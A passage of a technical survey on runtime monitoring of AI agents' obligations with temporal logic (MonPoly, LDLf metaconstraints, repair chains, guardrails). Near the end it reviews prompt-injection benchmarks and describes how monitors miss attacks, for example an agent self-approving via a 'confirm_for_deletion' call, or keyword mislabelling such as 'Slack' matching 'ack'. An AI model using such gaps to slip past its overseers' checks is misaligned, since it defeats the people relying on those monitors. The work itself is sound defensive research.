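| 3 | Approval | Satisfied for good | Violated for now | Adds the file to the approved table |
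| 5 | Export | Satisfied for good | Violated for now | Finds the file in the table; no report |
| 20 | Notification | Satisfied for good | Violated for now | Nothing to do |
| 30 | Acknowledgement | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for good | Stores the acknowledgement |
| 60 | Log ends | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for good | Settles the complaint from hour 0; no report |

If the supervisor never approves the export, the table of approved files is empty at hour 5, and MonPoly reports the file immediately.

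If the agent never acknowledges the complaint, the report comes much later. MonPoly has no clock of its own, so it detects the missed deadline only at the next entry, which here is the end of the log at hour 60. The report is timestamped with the time of the complaint, hour 0, so readers need to add 48 hours to find the time of the violation. An operator can get prompt reports by sending the monitor an empty entry at regular intervals.

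MonPoly also waits in the original log, where the agent acknowledges the complaint at hour 30. It calculates the delay from the interval in the formula, whatever happens in the meantime. It reports only violations, so the lack of a report at hour 40 doesn't show whether the agent has replied. A company that wants to see which duties are still open also needs the four verdicts.

By default, MonPoly adds a final entry with the largest possible timestamp to the log, which is equivalent to assuming that nothing happens after the log ends. If a second customer complains at hour 50 and the log ends before the agent's deadline at hour 98, MonPoly would report a violation even though the agent still has time to comply. Users should switch this behaviour off when auditing an agent that is still working.

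### Monitor formulas for each kind of obligation

The same approach gives a formula for every kind of obligation in the earlier table. In these formulas, q(x) is the event that triggers the obligation, p(x) is the required event, r(x) is a forbidden event, and b is the time limit.

| Kind | Violation formula | When MonPoly reports |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | q(x) ∧ ¬p(x) | Immediately |
| Maintenance | r(x) ∧ ◆[0,b] q(x) | Immediately |
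| Achievement, non-preemptive | q(x) ∧ ¬◇[0,b] p(x) | After b has passed |
| Achievement, preemptive | q(x) ∧ ¬◆p(x) ∧ ¬◇[0,b] p(x) | After b has passed |
| Perdurant, duty still open | ¬p(x) S(b,∞) q(x) | At each entry after b, until p(x) |

The formula for maintenance looks backwards from the forbidden event, and this makes a large difference. Norm K forbids the agent to delete the copy of an approved export for 720 hours. Suppose the agent exports the file at hour 5 and deletes the copy at hour 100. If the formula looks forward from the export, MonPoly won't report the deletion until after hour 725. The equivalent formula that looks backwards is:

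delete(f) ∧ ◆[0,720] (export(f) ∧ ◆ approve(f))

With this version, the monitor reports at hour 100. Basin, Krstić and colleagues also describe a newer monitor, TimelyMon, that can report violations before the whole interval has passed.

Looking backwards is riskier for duties to act. The perdurant formula in the last row reports complaints that are overdue and still open. If the agent acknowledges a complaint at hour 55 and the log has no entry between hours 48 and 55, the complaint is not both overdue and open at any entry, so the formula misses the violation. The company should run the achievement formula too.

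The 80-second rule for the Internet Computer has a related gap. Its formula checks the time between each new block and the previous one, so it reports a long pause only when the next block arrives. If a group of machines stopped producing blocks permanently, the rule would never report it.

### What the monitor must remember

For norm A, MonPoly needs the complaints and acknowledgements from roughly the last 48 hours. Norm M has no such limit, because an approval from three years ago still permits an export today, so the table of approved files keeps growing. Basin, Krstić and colleagues point out that a formula like ◆p(x) can require memory proportional to the whole trace. The earlier *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) proves that the space this type of monitor uses grows at most polynomially with the amount of data in the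 log so far.

The company can avoid the problem by letting approvals expire. If M requires an approval within the last 30 days, written ◆[0,720] approve(f), the monitor can discard older ones. M also seems like a better norm with this limit.

### Formulas that MonPoly cannot monitor

MonPoly rejects formulas in which a future operator has no time limit. For a finished log, the user can add a limit longer than the log, but the new formula is not always equivalent to the original, and MonPoly may not produce its output until it has read the last entry.

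It also rejects formulas that could have infinitely many answers. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu give the example of a policy that a manager must approve every published report within six days. They first write it as:

∀r. ∀m. (publish(r) → ◇[0,6] approve(m, r))

MonPoly cannot monitor the negation, because if nobody approves a report, every possible value of m counts as a manager who failed to approve it. They therefore write the violation formula by hand:

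publish(r) ∧ ¬◇[0,6] ∃m. approve(m, r)

The second formula is presented as a rewriting of the first, but it changes the meaning. The first requires *every* m to approve the report, whereas the second requires at least one manager to do so, as the policy states. MonPoly's rejection of the first formula therefore exposed a mistake. The same mistake is easy to make with norm M if the log records which supervisor approved each file. The violation formula should then be export(f) ∧ ¬◆ ∃s. approve(s, f).

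An automaton can detect when norms conflict so that no continuation satisfies them all, as in the booking example. For MFOTL in general, this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can always give the right answer. MonPoly will eventually report a violation of any norm it accepts, but it may do so some time after the violation has become inevitable.

Monitors can also contain bugs. The same research group built VeriMon, a slower relative of MonPoly, and proved its algorithm correct with the proof assistant Isabelle. By running both monitors on random inputs, they found several previously unknown errors in MonPoly.

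### MonPoly at Google

In *Scalable Offline Monitoring*, Basin, Caronni and colleagues (2014) used MonPoly to check more than 35,000 computers with access to sensitive resources at Google. The logs covered about two years and contained 26 billion relevant events, which took up 0.4 terabytes.

They checked six policies, several of which resemble norms A and M. One let a computer obtain an authentication token only if the computer had been updated within the last three days, which has the form of M with an expiry date. Another required every remote login session to end within 24 hours, which has the form of A.

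A single machine would have needed about three weeks for each policy. Basin, Caronni and colleagues therefore divided the log into 10,000 slices, each containing all the events for a particular set of computers, and distributed the slices over 1,000 machines. Five of the policies then took two to two and a half hours each. The policy on login sessions took almost 12 hours, because its formula nests temporal operators and a few large slices were very slow, but 99% of its slices needed at most 8.2 minutes and 35 megabytes of memory.

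They don't disclose how many violations they found, because the data are sensitive, but they say the monitoring helped show when updates were failing on certain types of computers.

Slicing works here because no policy relates events on one computer to events on another. A company could slice its agents' logs by complaint for norm A and by file for norm M, but it would need to slice them by agent for a norm such as "no agent may handle more than 50 files a day".

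Live monitoring is harder to speed up. Basin, Dietiker and colleagues replayed three hours of production logs from the Internet Computer in real time, sending MonPoly about 144 events per second. MonPoly kept up with two of the four policies that applied to those logs, one that looked for serious error messages and one that counted unplanned reboots. It fell behind almost immediately on a policy about unauthorised connections, and after about 13 minutes on one that compared how often each machine wrote to its log with the median for its group. Norms A and M are much simpler to check than that last policy because each requires looking up a single complaint or file, so a live monitor could probably keep up with them at similar rates.

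## How does a monitor follow duties that arise from a violation?

Norm C copies the condition of norm M, so amending M can leave C out of date. A monitor can avoid this by activating C when its verdict on M becomes "violated for good".

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014) proposed *metaconstraints*, which are constraints that refer to the verdict on another constraint, in *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds obligations to the situation calculus, a logic of actions and their effects, but leaves duties that follow violations to future work. The planned approach is similar, in that an explicit statement that a primary obligation has been violated would trigger secondary obligations.

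### A logic that can refer to verdicts

LTL on finite traces isn't expressive enough for metaconstraints. A verdict depends on how the trace could continue, and LTL cannot always describe the set of traces that can still be extended to satisfy a formula. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore use *linear dynamic logic on finite traces* (LDLf), which combines temporal logic with regular expressions. LDLf can describe any set of traces that a finite automaton can recognise, and reasoning in it has the same computational complexity as in LTL on finite traces.

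An LDLf formula contains *path expressions*, which describe stretches of a trace:

- **a** matches one step at which a holds, and **true** matches any one step.
- **ρ₁; ρ₂** matches a stretch that fits ρ₁ followed by one that fits ρ₂.
- **ρ₁ + ρ₂** matches a stretch that fits either.
- **ρ∗** matches any number of repetitions of ρ, including none.
- **φ?** matches no steps at all, but requires φ to hold at that point.

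Two operators use these expressions. ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch starting here matches ρ and φ holds immediately after it. [ρ]φ means that φ holds after every stretch that matches ρ. For example, "eventually a" becomes ⟨true∗⟩a.

A program can turn the verdict "violated for good" into a formula as follows:

1. It builds the automaton for φ.
2. It marks as accepting every state from which the automaton can still reach an accepting state. The new automaton accepts exactly the traces that could still end up satisfying φ.
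3. It converts this automaton into a regular expression, pref_φ.
4. It does the same for ¬φ, which gives pref_¬φ.

A trace has permanently violated φ if it matches pref_¬φ and does not match pref_φ. In LDLf this is ⟨pref_¬φ⟩end ∧ ¬⟨pref_φ⟩end, where "end" means that no steps remain. De Giacomo and colleagues abbreviate this formula as ⟦φ = perm_false⟧ and write re⟦φ = perm_false⟧ for the path expression that matches all such traces. The other three verdicts have similar formulas, so any of them can be a trigger.

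### Repairs before and after the violation

De Giacomo and colleagues give two formulas for compensation, in which φ is the primary constraint and ψ the compensating one:

- **Plain**: ⟦φ = perm_false⟧ → ψ
- **Reactive**: ⟦φ = perm_false⟧ → ⟨re⟦φ = perm_false⟧⟩ψ

The plain formula evaluates ψ from the start of the trace, so a repair made before the violation counts. The reactive formula evaluates ψ only after φ has been permanently violated. Suppose the agent warns the data officer at hour 4 and exports a file without approval at hour 5. Under the plain formula, the warning counts as the notification that norm C requires, but under the reactive formula it does not.

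Their example of the reactive version comes from the ticket-booking process, in which no customer may both get a ticket and cancel, and one who does both must return the ticket. In their sample trace, the customer pays, accepts the regulations, cancels, gets the ticket anyway and then returns it. Before the customer gets the ticket, the compensation formula is satisfied for now. Getting the ticket violates the ban for good and changes the compensation formula to violated for now. Returning the ticket satisfies the compensation formula for good.

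The plain formula treats the secondary duty as preemptive, and the reactive formula treats it as non-preemptive. The reactive formula is usually the right one, but it fails in the booking example if a customer gets a ticket, returns it and then cancels. The cancellation violates the ban, so under the reactive formula the customer must return a ticket they no longer have. The plain formula is more sensible in this case because it counts the earlier return.

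### When the time for repair starts

The reactive formula is flawed because it only requires ψ to hold from *some* point after the violation. Its path expression matches the trace up to the violation and also every longer stretch, since the violation is permanent. The flaw makes no difference in the ticket example, where ψ is "eventually return the ticket".

If ψ is "delete the copy within 24 hours", the formula does not enforce the deadline. The path may stop at hour 5, hour 30 or hour 500, and a deletion within 24 hours of any of these points satisfies the formula. The problem is worse for a repair that the agent must maintain, such as "never contact this customer again". The path may cover the whole trace, and "never" is trivially true of the empty remainder, so no behaviour can violate the formula.

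The remedy is to stop the path at the first violation. For one file, let o stand for any event other than an approval or an export of that file. Norm C, triggered by the violation of M, is then:

[o∗; export](◇≤24 notify ∧ ◇≤24 delete)

Only the stretch that ends with the first unapproved export can match this path. If the agent never makes such an export, no stretch matches and the formula is true. For other constraints, a programmer can keep only the paths that end when the automaton first enters a "violated for good" state.

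Under this formula, a repair counts only from the step after the export, which suits notification and deletion. It does not suit a rule that any unapproved export must be encrypted, because the encryption is part of the export itself. For this reason, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance*, include the violating step in the period for repair, with the gentle murderer as their example. Their framework checks the design of a business process before anyone runs it, so it can formally trigger the secondary duty one step before the violation. A live monitor cannot detect a violation before it happens, but it can get the same result by testing the violating event against the secondary duty when the event arrives.

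But including the violating step brings back the problem of early repairs, because facts carry over from step to step in this framework. A notification at hour 4 would fulfil the secondary duty as soon as the agent violates M at hour 5, unless the monitor checks for events instead of facts.

FLAVOR is an event-based language for auditing logs against contracts and privacy policies. Its verdicts are "satisfied", "breached" and "pending". In *FLAVOR*, Thion and Le Métayer define an operator that joins a primary duty to a secondary one. If the agent fulfils the primary duty, the whole rule is satisfied. If the agent breaches the primary duty at event j, the auditing program evaluates the secondary duty starting with event j itself.

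Including event j is necessary because FLAVOR has no clock and detects a missed deadline only at the next event. In one of its examples, a customer must pay 20,000 euros within two weeks of receiving software, and a late customer must pay 5% more. If the first event after the deadline is a payment of 21,000 euros, FLAVOR detects the breach at that payment, which also repairs it. A program that started with the event after j would miss the payment.

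### The state machine for norms M and C

With the trigger anchored at the first violation, norms M and C fit into one small machine for each file:

| State | Verdict on M | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| Released | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for good |
| Repair owed | Violated for good | Violated for now |
| Repaired | Violated for good | Satisfied for good |
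| Finally violated | Violated for good | Violated for good |

The machine starts in the state "in force". An approval moves it to "released", where it stays. If an export comes first, the machine moves to "repair owed" and starts a 24-hour clock. It also keeps a list of what the agent still has to do, initially the notification and the deletion. When the list is empty, the machine moves to "repaired". If the 24 hours run out first, it moves to "finally violated".

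A strict finite automaton has no list and no clock, so it needs a separate state for each combination of outstanding duties and hours left. With hourly ticks, "repair owed" alone needs about 75 states. A programmer would store the list and the export time instead.

On the example log with the approval removed, the machine runs as follows:

| Hour | Event | State | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Customer complains | In force | – |
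| 5 | Agent exports the file | Repair owed | Notification, deletion |
| 20 | Agent notifies the data officer | Repair owed | Deletion |
| 29 | Deadline passes | Finally violated | – |
| 30 | Agent acknowledges the complaint | Finally violated | – |
| 60 | Log ends | Finally violated | – |

If the company later allows court-ordered exports, it only has to add a transition from "in force" to "released" that a court order triggers. It doesn't have to edit Norm C, because an export under a court order no longer leads to "repair owed".

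The company should look at both verdicts, not just the one for C. C is permanently satisfied in "released", where somebody approved the export, and in "repaired", where the agent leaked a file and cleaned up. FLAVOR's combined rule loses the same information, since its verdict is "satisfied" whether the customer paid on time or paid the penalty. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues distinguish traces that fulfil the obligation from traces that fulfil a compensation.

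### Chains of repairs

The agent can also violate the duty to repair. Suppose the company adds a norm W: if the copy still exists when the 24 hours run out, an administrator must wipe the disk within the next 48 hours. A violation of C triggers W, just as a violation of M triggers C. In the machine, a new state, "wipe owed", replaces "finally violated" and has its own clock. In the run above, the machine would enter this state at hour 29 and stay there until an administrator wipes the disk or hour 77 passes. W would still be open when the log ends at hour 60.

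Colombo Tosatto and colleagues write such a chain with the "otherwise" operator, as a primary obligation followed by Ω₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Ωₙ. Each Ω has only a content and a deadline, since its trigger is always the violation of the obligation before it. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* gives a temporal definition of the same operator, but only for a maintenance obligation repaired by an achievement obligation. Other combinations need their own definitions. A trigger that refers to a verdict works for every combination, provided that the primary duty can reach that verdict.

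In the chain from M to C to W, C requires the agent to notify the data officer and delete the copy, but the verdict "violated for good" doesn't distinguish between these duties. If the agent deletes the copy at hour 10 but never notifies the data officer, C is violated and the administrator has to wipe a disk that no longer holds the copy. The company should therefore split C into a duty to notify and a duty to delete, and let only a missed deletion trigger W.

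W also falls on somebody other than the agent. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) describes a similar case in the Act, in which a notified body, an organisation that assesses AI systems, breaks its duties and the resulting duty falls on the authority that supervises it. A monitor for such a chain has to read the administrator's log as well as the agent's, and it should not hold the agent responsible if the administrator forgets to carry out W.

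No chain of obligations can repair every violation. *Agents as Software* (2026) distinguishes wrong turns, such as a skipped confirmation, from violations that cross a point of no return. If an outsider has already read the exported file, deleting the copy only limits the damage. The company can still require this deletion of the agent, but it should be cautious about treating the violation as repaired.

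### Primary duties without a deadline

A duty to act that has no deadline is never definitively violated on an open-ended run, so a secondary duty triggered by its violation never comes into force. If norm A required the agent to acknowledge complaints but set no deadline, no customer would ever receive credit under a norm that offers it when the agent fails to acknowledge a complaint.

The same thing can happen further down a chain of duties. Thion and Le Métayer prove that a FLAVOR duty to act can't be breached if no event can match its deadline, and they find this fault in their own software contract. The contract gives the customer two weeks to pay but sets no deadline for the late payment with its 5% penalty, so a customer who never pays breaches the first duty but never the second. They suggest giving the penalty payment a deadline half as long as the original period.

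Another option is to treat the end of the run as the deadline. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues assume that the last step of a process triggers every deadline. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) takes a similar approach for language-model agents. When a session ends, its monitor reminds the agent of any open duties and counts those it still doesn't fulfil as failed. This approach always produces a verdict, but only once the session is over, so any secondary duty has to fall on a later session or on a person. The verdict can also come too early. If the session in the example ended at hour 20, the agent would fail norm C with nine hours left to delete the copy.

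The verdict "violated for now" is a poor trigger for a repair, because a duty to acknowledge a complaint has that verdict from the moment the complaint arrives, and the customer would get the credit at once. But it works well for prohibitions that should apply while a duty is open. De Giacomo and colleagues write these as [re⟦φ = s⟧](¬a ∨ end), which forbids action a whenever the verdict on φ is s. In their example, a customer who has paid can't get the ticket until they accept the regulations. A company could likewise forbid its agent to close a complaint that it hasn't acknowledged, and the monitor could report a violation of this ban even if the acknowledgement had no deadline.

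### Duties that survive their violation

A perdurant obligation stays in force after it is violated. Governatori (2014) points out in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* that the process then has to account for both the original duty and the penalty. A chain moves from one duty to the next, so it can wrongly suggest that the first duty is over.

Suppose the company makes norm A perdurant and adds that a late agent must offer the customer a credit within 24 hours. If the agent misses the deadline at hour 48 and offers the credit at hour 50, a simple chain counts the violation as repaired, even though the customer may never get a reply. The secondary norm should require both the credit and the acknowledgement, each with its own deadline. The machine then has to track two open duties at once, as it does for notification and deletion.

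FLAVOR's software contract combines the debt and the penalty into a single payment of 21,000 euros. A late customer who pays the original 20,000 euros on Monday and the remaining 1,000 on Tuesday has paid everything, but the rule stays pending because neither payment matches it. Making the debt and the penalty separate duties would avoid this.

Norm M is perdurant too, but the machine above doesn't capture this. Once it has left "in force", it ignores any further export.

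### Matching repairs to violations

Suppose the agent exports the same file without approval at hour 5 and again at hour 20, notifies the data officer at hour 22 and deletes one copy at hour 25. The machine moves to "repaired", although the second copy still exists. The framework of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues has the same limitation, because triggering an obligation that is already active has no effect. Restarting the clock at the second export would be no better, because the agent could then postpone the first deletion by exporting the file again.

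The monitor needs a separate instance of the duty for each violation. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, by Modgil, Oren and colleagues, represents a norm as a network of five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. Whenever the norm's condition comes true, the monitor copies the network and fills in the details. In the paper's aerospace example, an order to repair an engine creates a copy for that engine with its own seven-day limit, and the monitor runs the copies side by side.

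These networks are deliberately independent. The monitor reports violations to a manager program, which imposes the sanctions, so nothing inside the monitor links M to C. One could add the link by treating the monitor's report on M as an observation that activates C. The trigger should be the report of the violation, not the norm's final status, which can omit an earlier violation. In their example of a duty to drive on the left, the network moves back to "not violated" when the driver returns to the left. If the journey ends there, the norm expires as fulfilled, even if the driver spent most of the trip on the right.

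Separate instances only help if each repair is linked to the violation it belongs to. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* shows how the language eFLINT makes such links by recording each duty with its holder, the person to whom it is owed and any related details. For example, Bob owes David 140 for a watch he won at auction. Permissions also need to be linked to specific cases. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that arranges medical evacuations, where authority obtained for one casualty doesn't cover another. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that precise rules have to tie an approval to a specific object.

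The file name is not specific enough for norm C. Suppose the agent exports a file without approval at hour 5, a supervisor approves the file at hour 10, and the agent exports it again at hour 12. C requires the agent to delete the first copy by hour 29, while K requires it to keep the second until hour 732. Both norms refer to delete(f), so from hour 12 the agent can't comply with both. De Giacomo and colleagues have a metaconstraint that ranks two constraints in case of conflict, but a ranking would be the wrong remedy here because the duties concern different copies. The company should give each copy an identifier x. In MFOTL, the two violations of C are then:

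- export(f, x) ∧ ¬◆approve(f) ∧ ¬◇[0,24] delete(x)
- export(f, x) ∧ ¬◆approve(f) ∧ ¬◇[0,24] notify(x)

The first formula returns every copy from an unapproved export that the agent failed to delete in time. However, both formulas repeat the condition of M. The company can avoid this by defining "unapproved export of x" once and having a program insert the definition into both formulas.

FLAVOR also has variables, and each invoice creates its own duty to pay. But the contract matches payments to invoices only by the amount and the two parties. If a supplier sends the same customer two invoices for 500 euros a week apart, a single payment of 500 euros satisfies both duties if it is made after the second invoice and before either is due. Matching on an invoice number as well would solve this.

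| Approach | When repair can start | Several violations of one norm |
|---|---|---|
| De Giacomo and colleagues, reactive formula | At the step after the violation | One shared duty |
| Colombo Tosatto and colleagues | At the violating step | One shared duty while it is active |
| Thion and Le Métayer | At the event that reveals the breach | One duty for each triggering event |
| Modgil and colleagues | When the manager acts on the report | One network for each instance |

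A monitor that uses variables or copies of networks can only work from what the log records. If the agent's delete tool logs the file's name but not which copy it removed, the monitor can't determine whether the agent has repaired the first leak or the second.

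## What do the logs of today's AI agents let a monitor check?

Many developers already place programs between AI agents and their tools to block harmful calls. These *guardrails* read the same events that a norm monitor would. Most of their rules are prohibitions like norm M. The recorded runs that researchers use to test such rules leave out much of what a monitor would need to check norms A, C and K.

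### Rules about the next tool call

AgentSpec and Progent are two languages for writing guardrail rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a 2026 study by Nikolaos Kekatos and colleagues, gives some typical guardrail rules: refuse payments above a certain amount, allow only the tools listed for the current task, and ask the user before any deletion. Such rules depend on the pending call and, at most, a flag from earlier in the session. AgentSpec also has a formal semantics and some rules that refer to the agent's history.

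*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A list of allowed tools has to include one for reading transactions and one for sending money, so the agent can send any amount to anybody. A stricter rule would have to specify the payee and the amount, but nobody knows these until the agent reads the transactions. Progent handles such cases by having a language model rewrite the rules after every call.

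Sapien, built by Google researchers, instead uses rules that cover the whole sequence of calls. A policy is a regular expression, so "read_inbox . send_email" allows the agent to send an email only after reading the inbox. Other operators allow a choice between calls, repetition, or two subtasks whose calls are interleaved in any way. A policy can also store the result of one call and compare a later call with it, for example to require that a refund match a sender and an amount in the transaction history. Sapien turns the policy into an automaton and refuses any call after which the run could no longer complete an allowed sequence.

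Several other tools use temporal rules. *VIGIL* (2026) writes its policies in the form of access-control rules but checks the whole run against them, and it identifies the call that broke a policy. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes two more tools. Agent-C applies temporal constraints while the model generates a tool call, and CaMeLoT checks the agent's whole plan before the agent carries it out. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic is now the dominant specification language in research on verifying such agents.

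### Policies on the whole path

Kaptein and colleagues give the general argument for rules about sequences of steps. They define a policy as a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ), where A is the agent, P is the list of steps it has completed, s\* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a record shared by all of a company's agents. The function returns the probability that s\* would violate the policy.

Access control is the special case that uses only A and the type of action. It returns 0 if the agent may use the tool and 1 if it may not. Because it doesn't use P, it returns the same value for an email whether or not the agent read a database first. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes some paths less likely but doesn't evaluate them, so it isn't a policy in this sense.

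Sometimes a monitor cannot detect a violation even from one agent's whole path. Suppose a bank must keep its advisory work separate from its trading. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so the monitor can detect the violation only from Σ, which records who has seen what.

For most policies, Kaptein and colleagues replace P with a few running values, such as the number of steps so far and whether any approval has occurred. These values work like the state of an automaton.

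Their method of combining policies is less convincing. They calculate the probability of at least one violation as 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), which is correct only if the violations are independent. Violations of policies that concern the same email usually aren't. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, even if the same attachment caused all ten scores. Most of their example policies return only 0 or 1, which avoids the problem.

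The function also requires a proposed action, and an agent that ignores a complaint doesn't propose one. The company would therefore still need a clock to check norm A.

### Replaying recorded runs through MonPoly

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well rules about history work on runs that other researchers had already recorded. They wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic and replayed the runs through MonPoly, without running any agent again. The runs came from three benchmarks:

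- **AgentDojo** tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Its tasks involve banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack.
- **STAC** contains 483 attacks, each a series of harmless-looking calls that ends in a harmful one.
- **R-Judge** contains 571 agent records, which its authors labelled safe or unsafe.

The study applied five obligations, all with the same form as norm M. The one for destructive actions is:

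□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The other four cover switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing a setting or operating a device. A program classifies each tool call by keywords in the tool's name, so "delete" and "cancel" indicate a destructive action and "confirm" and "approve" indicate an approval.

| Runs | Monitor reported a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
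| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o. Across the 22 models in the benchmark's undefended runs, the monitor reported 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs, depending on the model. VeriMon and a third monitor, DejaVu, reported the same 347 STAC attacks as MonPoly, so a bug in the monitor is unlikely to explain the result.

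These rates provide little evidence about temporal logic, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so ◆approved(a) is never true and "no risky action without approval" becomes "no risky action". A keyword list would give the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where legitimate users also want to pay people, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs.

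A benign run in which the agent pays a bill without a recorded approval does violate the obligation as written, so the 29.3% is not an error rate in the usual sense either. But the user asked the agent to pay the bill, and most people would regard that request as permission. The request also counts as permission in Sapien, where a language model writes each policy from the user's request. Tiffany and colleagues report that these policies rule out 93–95% of AgentDojo's attacks, even if the attacker controls the agent completely, while the agent's success rate stays within a few percent of an unrestricted agent's. The two studies' detection rates aren't directly comparable because they measure different things, but the results suggest that a company should record the user's request as a permission with a definite scope.

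Kekatos and colleagues also measured how early the reports came. In 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, the monitor reported something before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it did so at that call. The first figure may overstate how often the monitor detected the attack early, because an early report can concern any risky action, including a payment that the user wanted.

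In one STAC attack, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes the record. The monitor counts the agent's own call to "confirm_for_deletion" as an approval, so it reports nothing, even though the deletion is the harmful step. A company with a rule like norm M should therefore specify who can give an approval.

### Naming the payee

Kekatos and colleagues then replaced the general rule about money with one about the particular payee. The agent may pay only somebody who has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data:

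□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

(The paper prints □ ∀p. (transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)), which would mean that the agent is always paying every possible payee and that none of them is known. The part in brackets is the condition for a violation.)

They did the same for emails, which the agent may send only to someone who has already appeared in the user's contacts or similar records. Each row below covers one rule for GPT-4o.

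| Rule | Successful attacks reported | Benign runs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: payment needs approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: payee must be known | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: sending needs approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: recipient must be known | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The benign figures for GPT-4o rest on only 25 banking runs and 46 office runs. Across all the available models, the payee rule removed 75 reports from 700 benign banking runs, and the recipient rule removed 37 from 1,376 benign office runs. Neither rule could have added reports, because the narrower rule can only report a run that the general one reports too. The size of the reduction, about 11 percentage points for banking and 3 for office work, is therefore more useful than the finding by Kekatos and colleagues that it is highly significant.

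These rules are the study's best evidence for monitoring a run's history, since the same payment is acceptable in one run and a violation in another. However, they no longer check approval, so a payment of the wrong amount to a known supplier would pass. The study proposes tying each approval to an exact payee and amount, but the recorded runs lack the information needed to test this. Trace content that the monitor cannot authenticate can also mislead it.

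### From tool calls to typed events

These verdicts all depend on assigning tool calls to the right classes. Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand and compared their labels with the program's. The program chose the right main class for 47 of the names (87%). Of the labels it assigned, 90% were correct, and it assigned 84% of those it should have.

A small error in a keyword list can greatly affect detection. The original list for approvals included "ack" (for "acknowledge"), which also matches "Slack". The program therefore treated 595 calls to tools such as "invite_user_to_slack" as approvals, and each one suppressed every later report in its run. Correcting the approval keywords raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

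Using the hand-made labels for those 54 tools raised the detection rate across AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it also raised the share of benign runs the monitor reported from 29.3% to 43.9%. Since the hand-made labels are more accurate, the increase in reported benign runs suggests that the rules themselves are too broad.

The corrected keywords would still misclassify some of the customer-service agent's calls. "Acknowledge" remains on the list of approvals, so a call to "acknowledge_complaint" would count as permission for every later export. If the agent instead acknowledged the complaint with a tool named "send_email", the program would classify the message as an export. A company can avoid both problems by assigning its tools to classes by hand, which is practical for a few dozen tools.

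### What the logs leave out

The study also checked whether the benchmarks contain the information needed for rules about past events. It found no explicit approvals in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six in the 483 STAC attacks and two in the 571 R-Judge records. All three benchmarks record the order of calls but not their actual times. Roughly a third to a half of the runs identify the object that a call affects.

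Better record-keeping alone would not supply the missing approvals. Each AgentDojo run contains one user message, which sets the task, so the user cannot approve anything the agent proposes later. STAC's users write more often, but they give permission before the harmful step in only three of its 483 runs.

Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers and must get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. The agent called a tool that changes something in 88.7% of the runs. The customer gave permission in words before the change in 52.5% of all runs, or about 59% of the runs where the confirmation rule applied.

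That leaves roughly 700 runs in which the agent made a change and the search found no permission beforehand. Some of these are probably real violations, and in others the customer may have agreed in words that the search missed. The study reports no detection rates for τ-bench because the benchmark has no labelled attacks. But a norm like M doesn't need labelled attacks, because it requires only that the customer confirmed the change, and people could check that by reading a sample of the conversations.

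Kekatos and colleagues propose a record with twelve fields for each event. The benchmarks already supply tool and action, and sometimes object and recipient. They lack approval_id, session_id, trust_domain, timestamp, state_before and state_after. The remaining two fields are actor and source. The table applies this record to the four norms.

| Norm | What the monitor must know | Fields that would help | What is still missing |
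|---|---|---|---|
| A: acknowledge a complaint | Which complaint, and when | timestamp, object, session_id | An event when the deadline passes |
| M: no unapproved export | Who approved this file, and when | timestamp, actor, object, approval_id | A list of people entitled to approve |
| C: notify and delete | Which copy came from the unapproved export | timestamp, object, approval_id | A link from the export to the copy |
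| K: keep an approved copy | Which copy came from the approved export | timestamp, object, approval_id | The same link |

An export involves a file and a new copy, but the record has only one object field. The copy's identifier might appear in state_after, but a separate field would be safer. With that field, the record would support checks of all four norms.

Many of the recorded runs come from older models. The detailed AgentDojo results use a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and the τ-bench runs come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Today's agents are far more capable and work for much longer, so the detection rates may not apply to them. The audit's findings are probably less affected, because even a more capable agent cannot obtain an approval in a benchmark that never lets the user reply.

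### Duties to act and duties to repair

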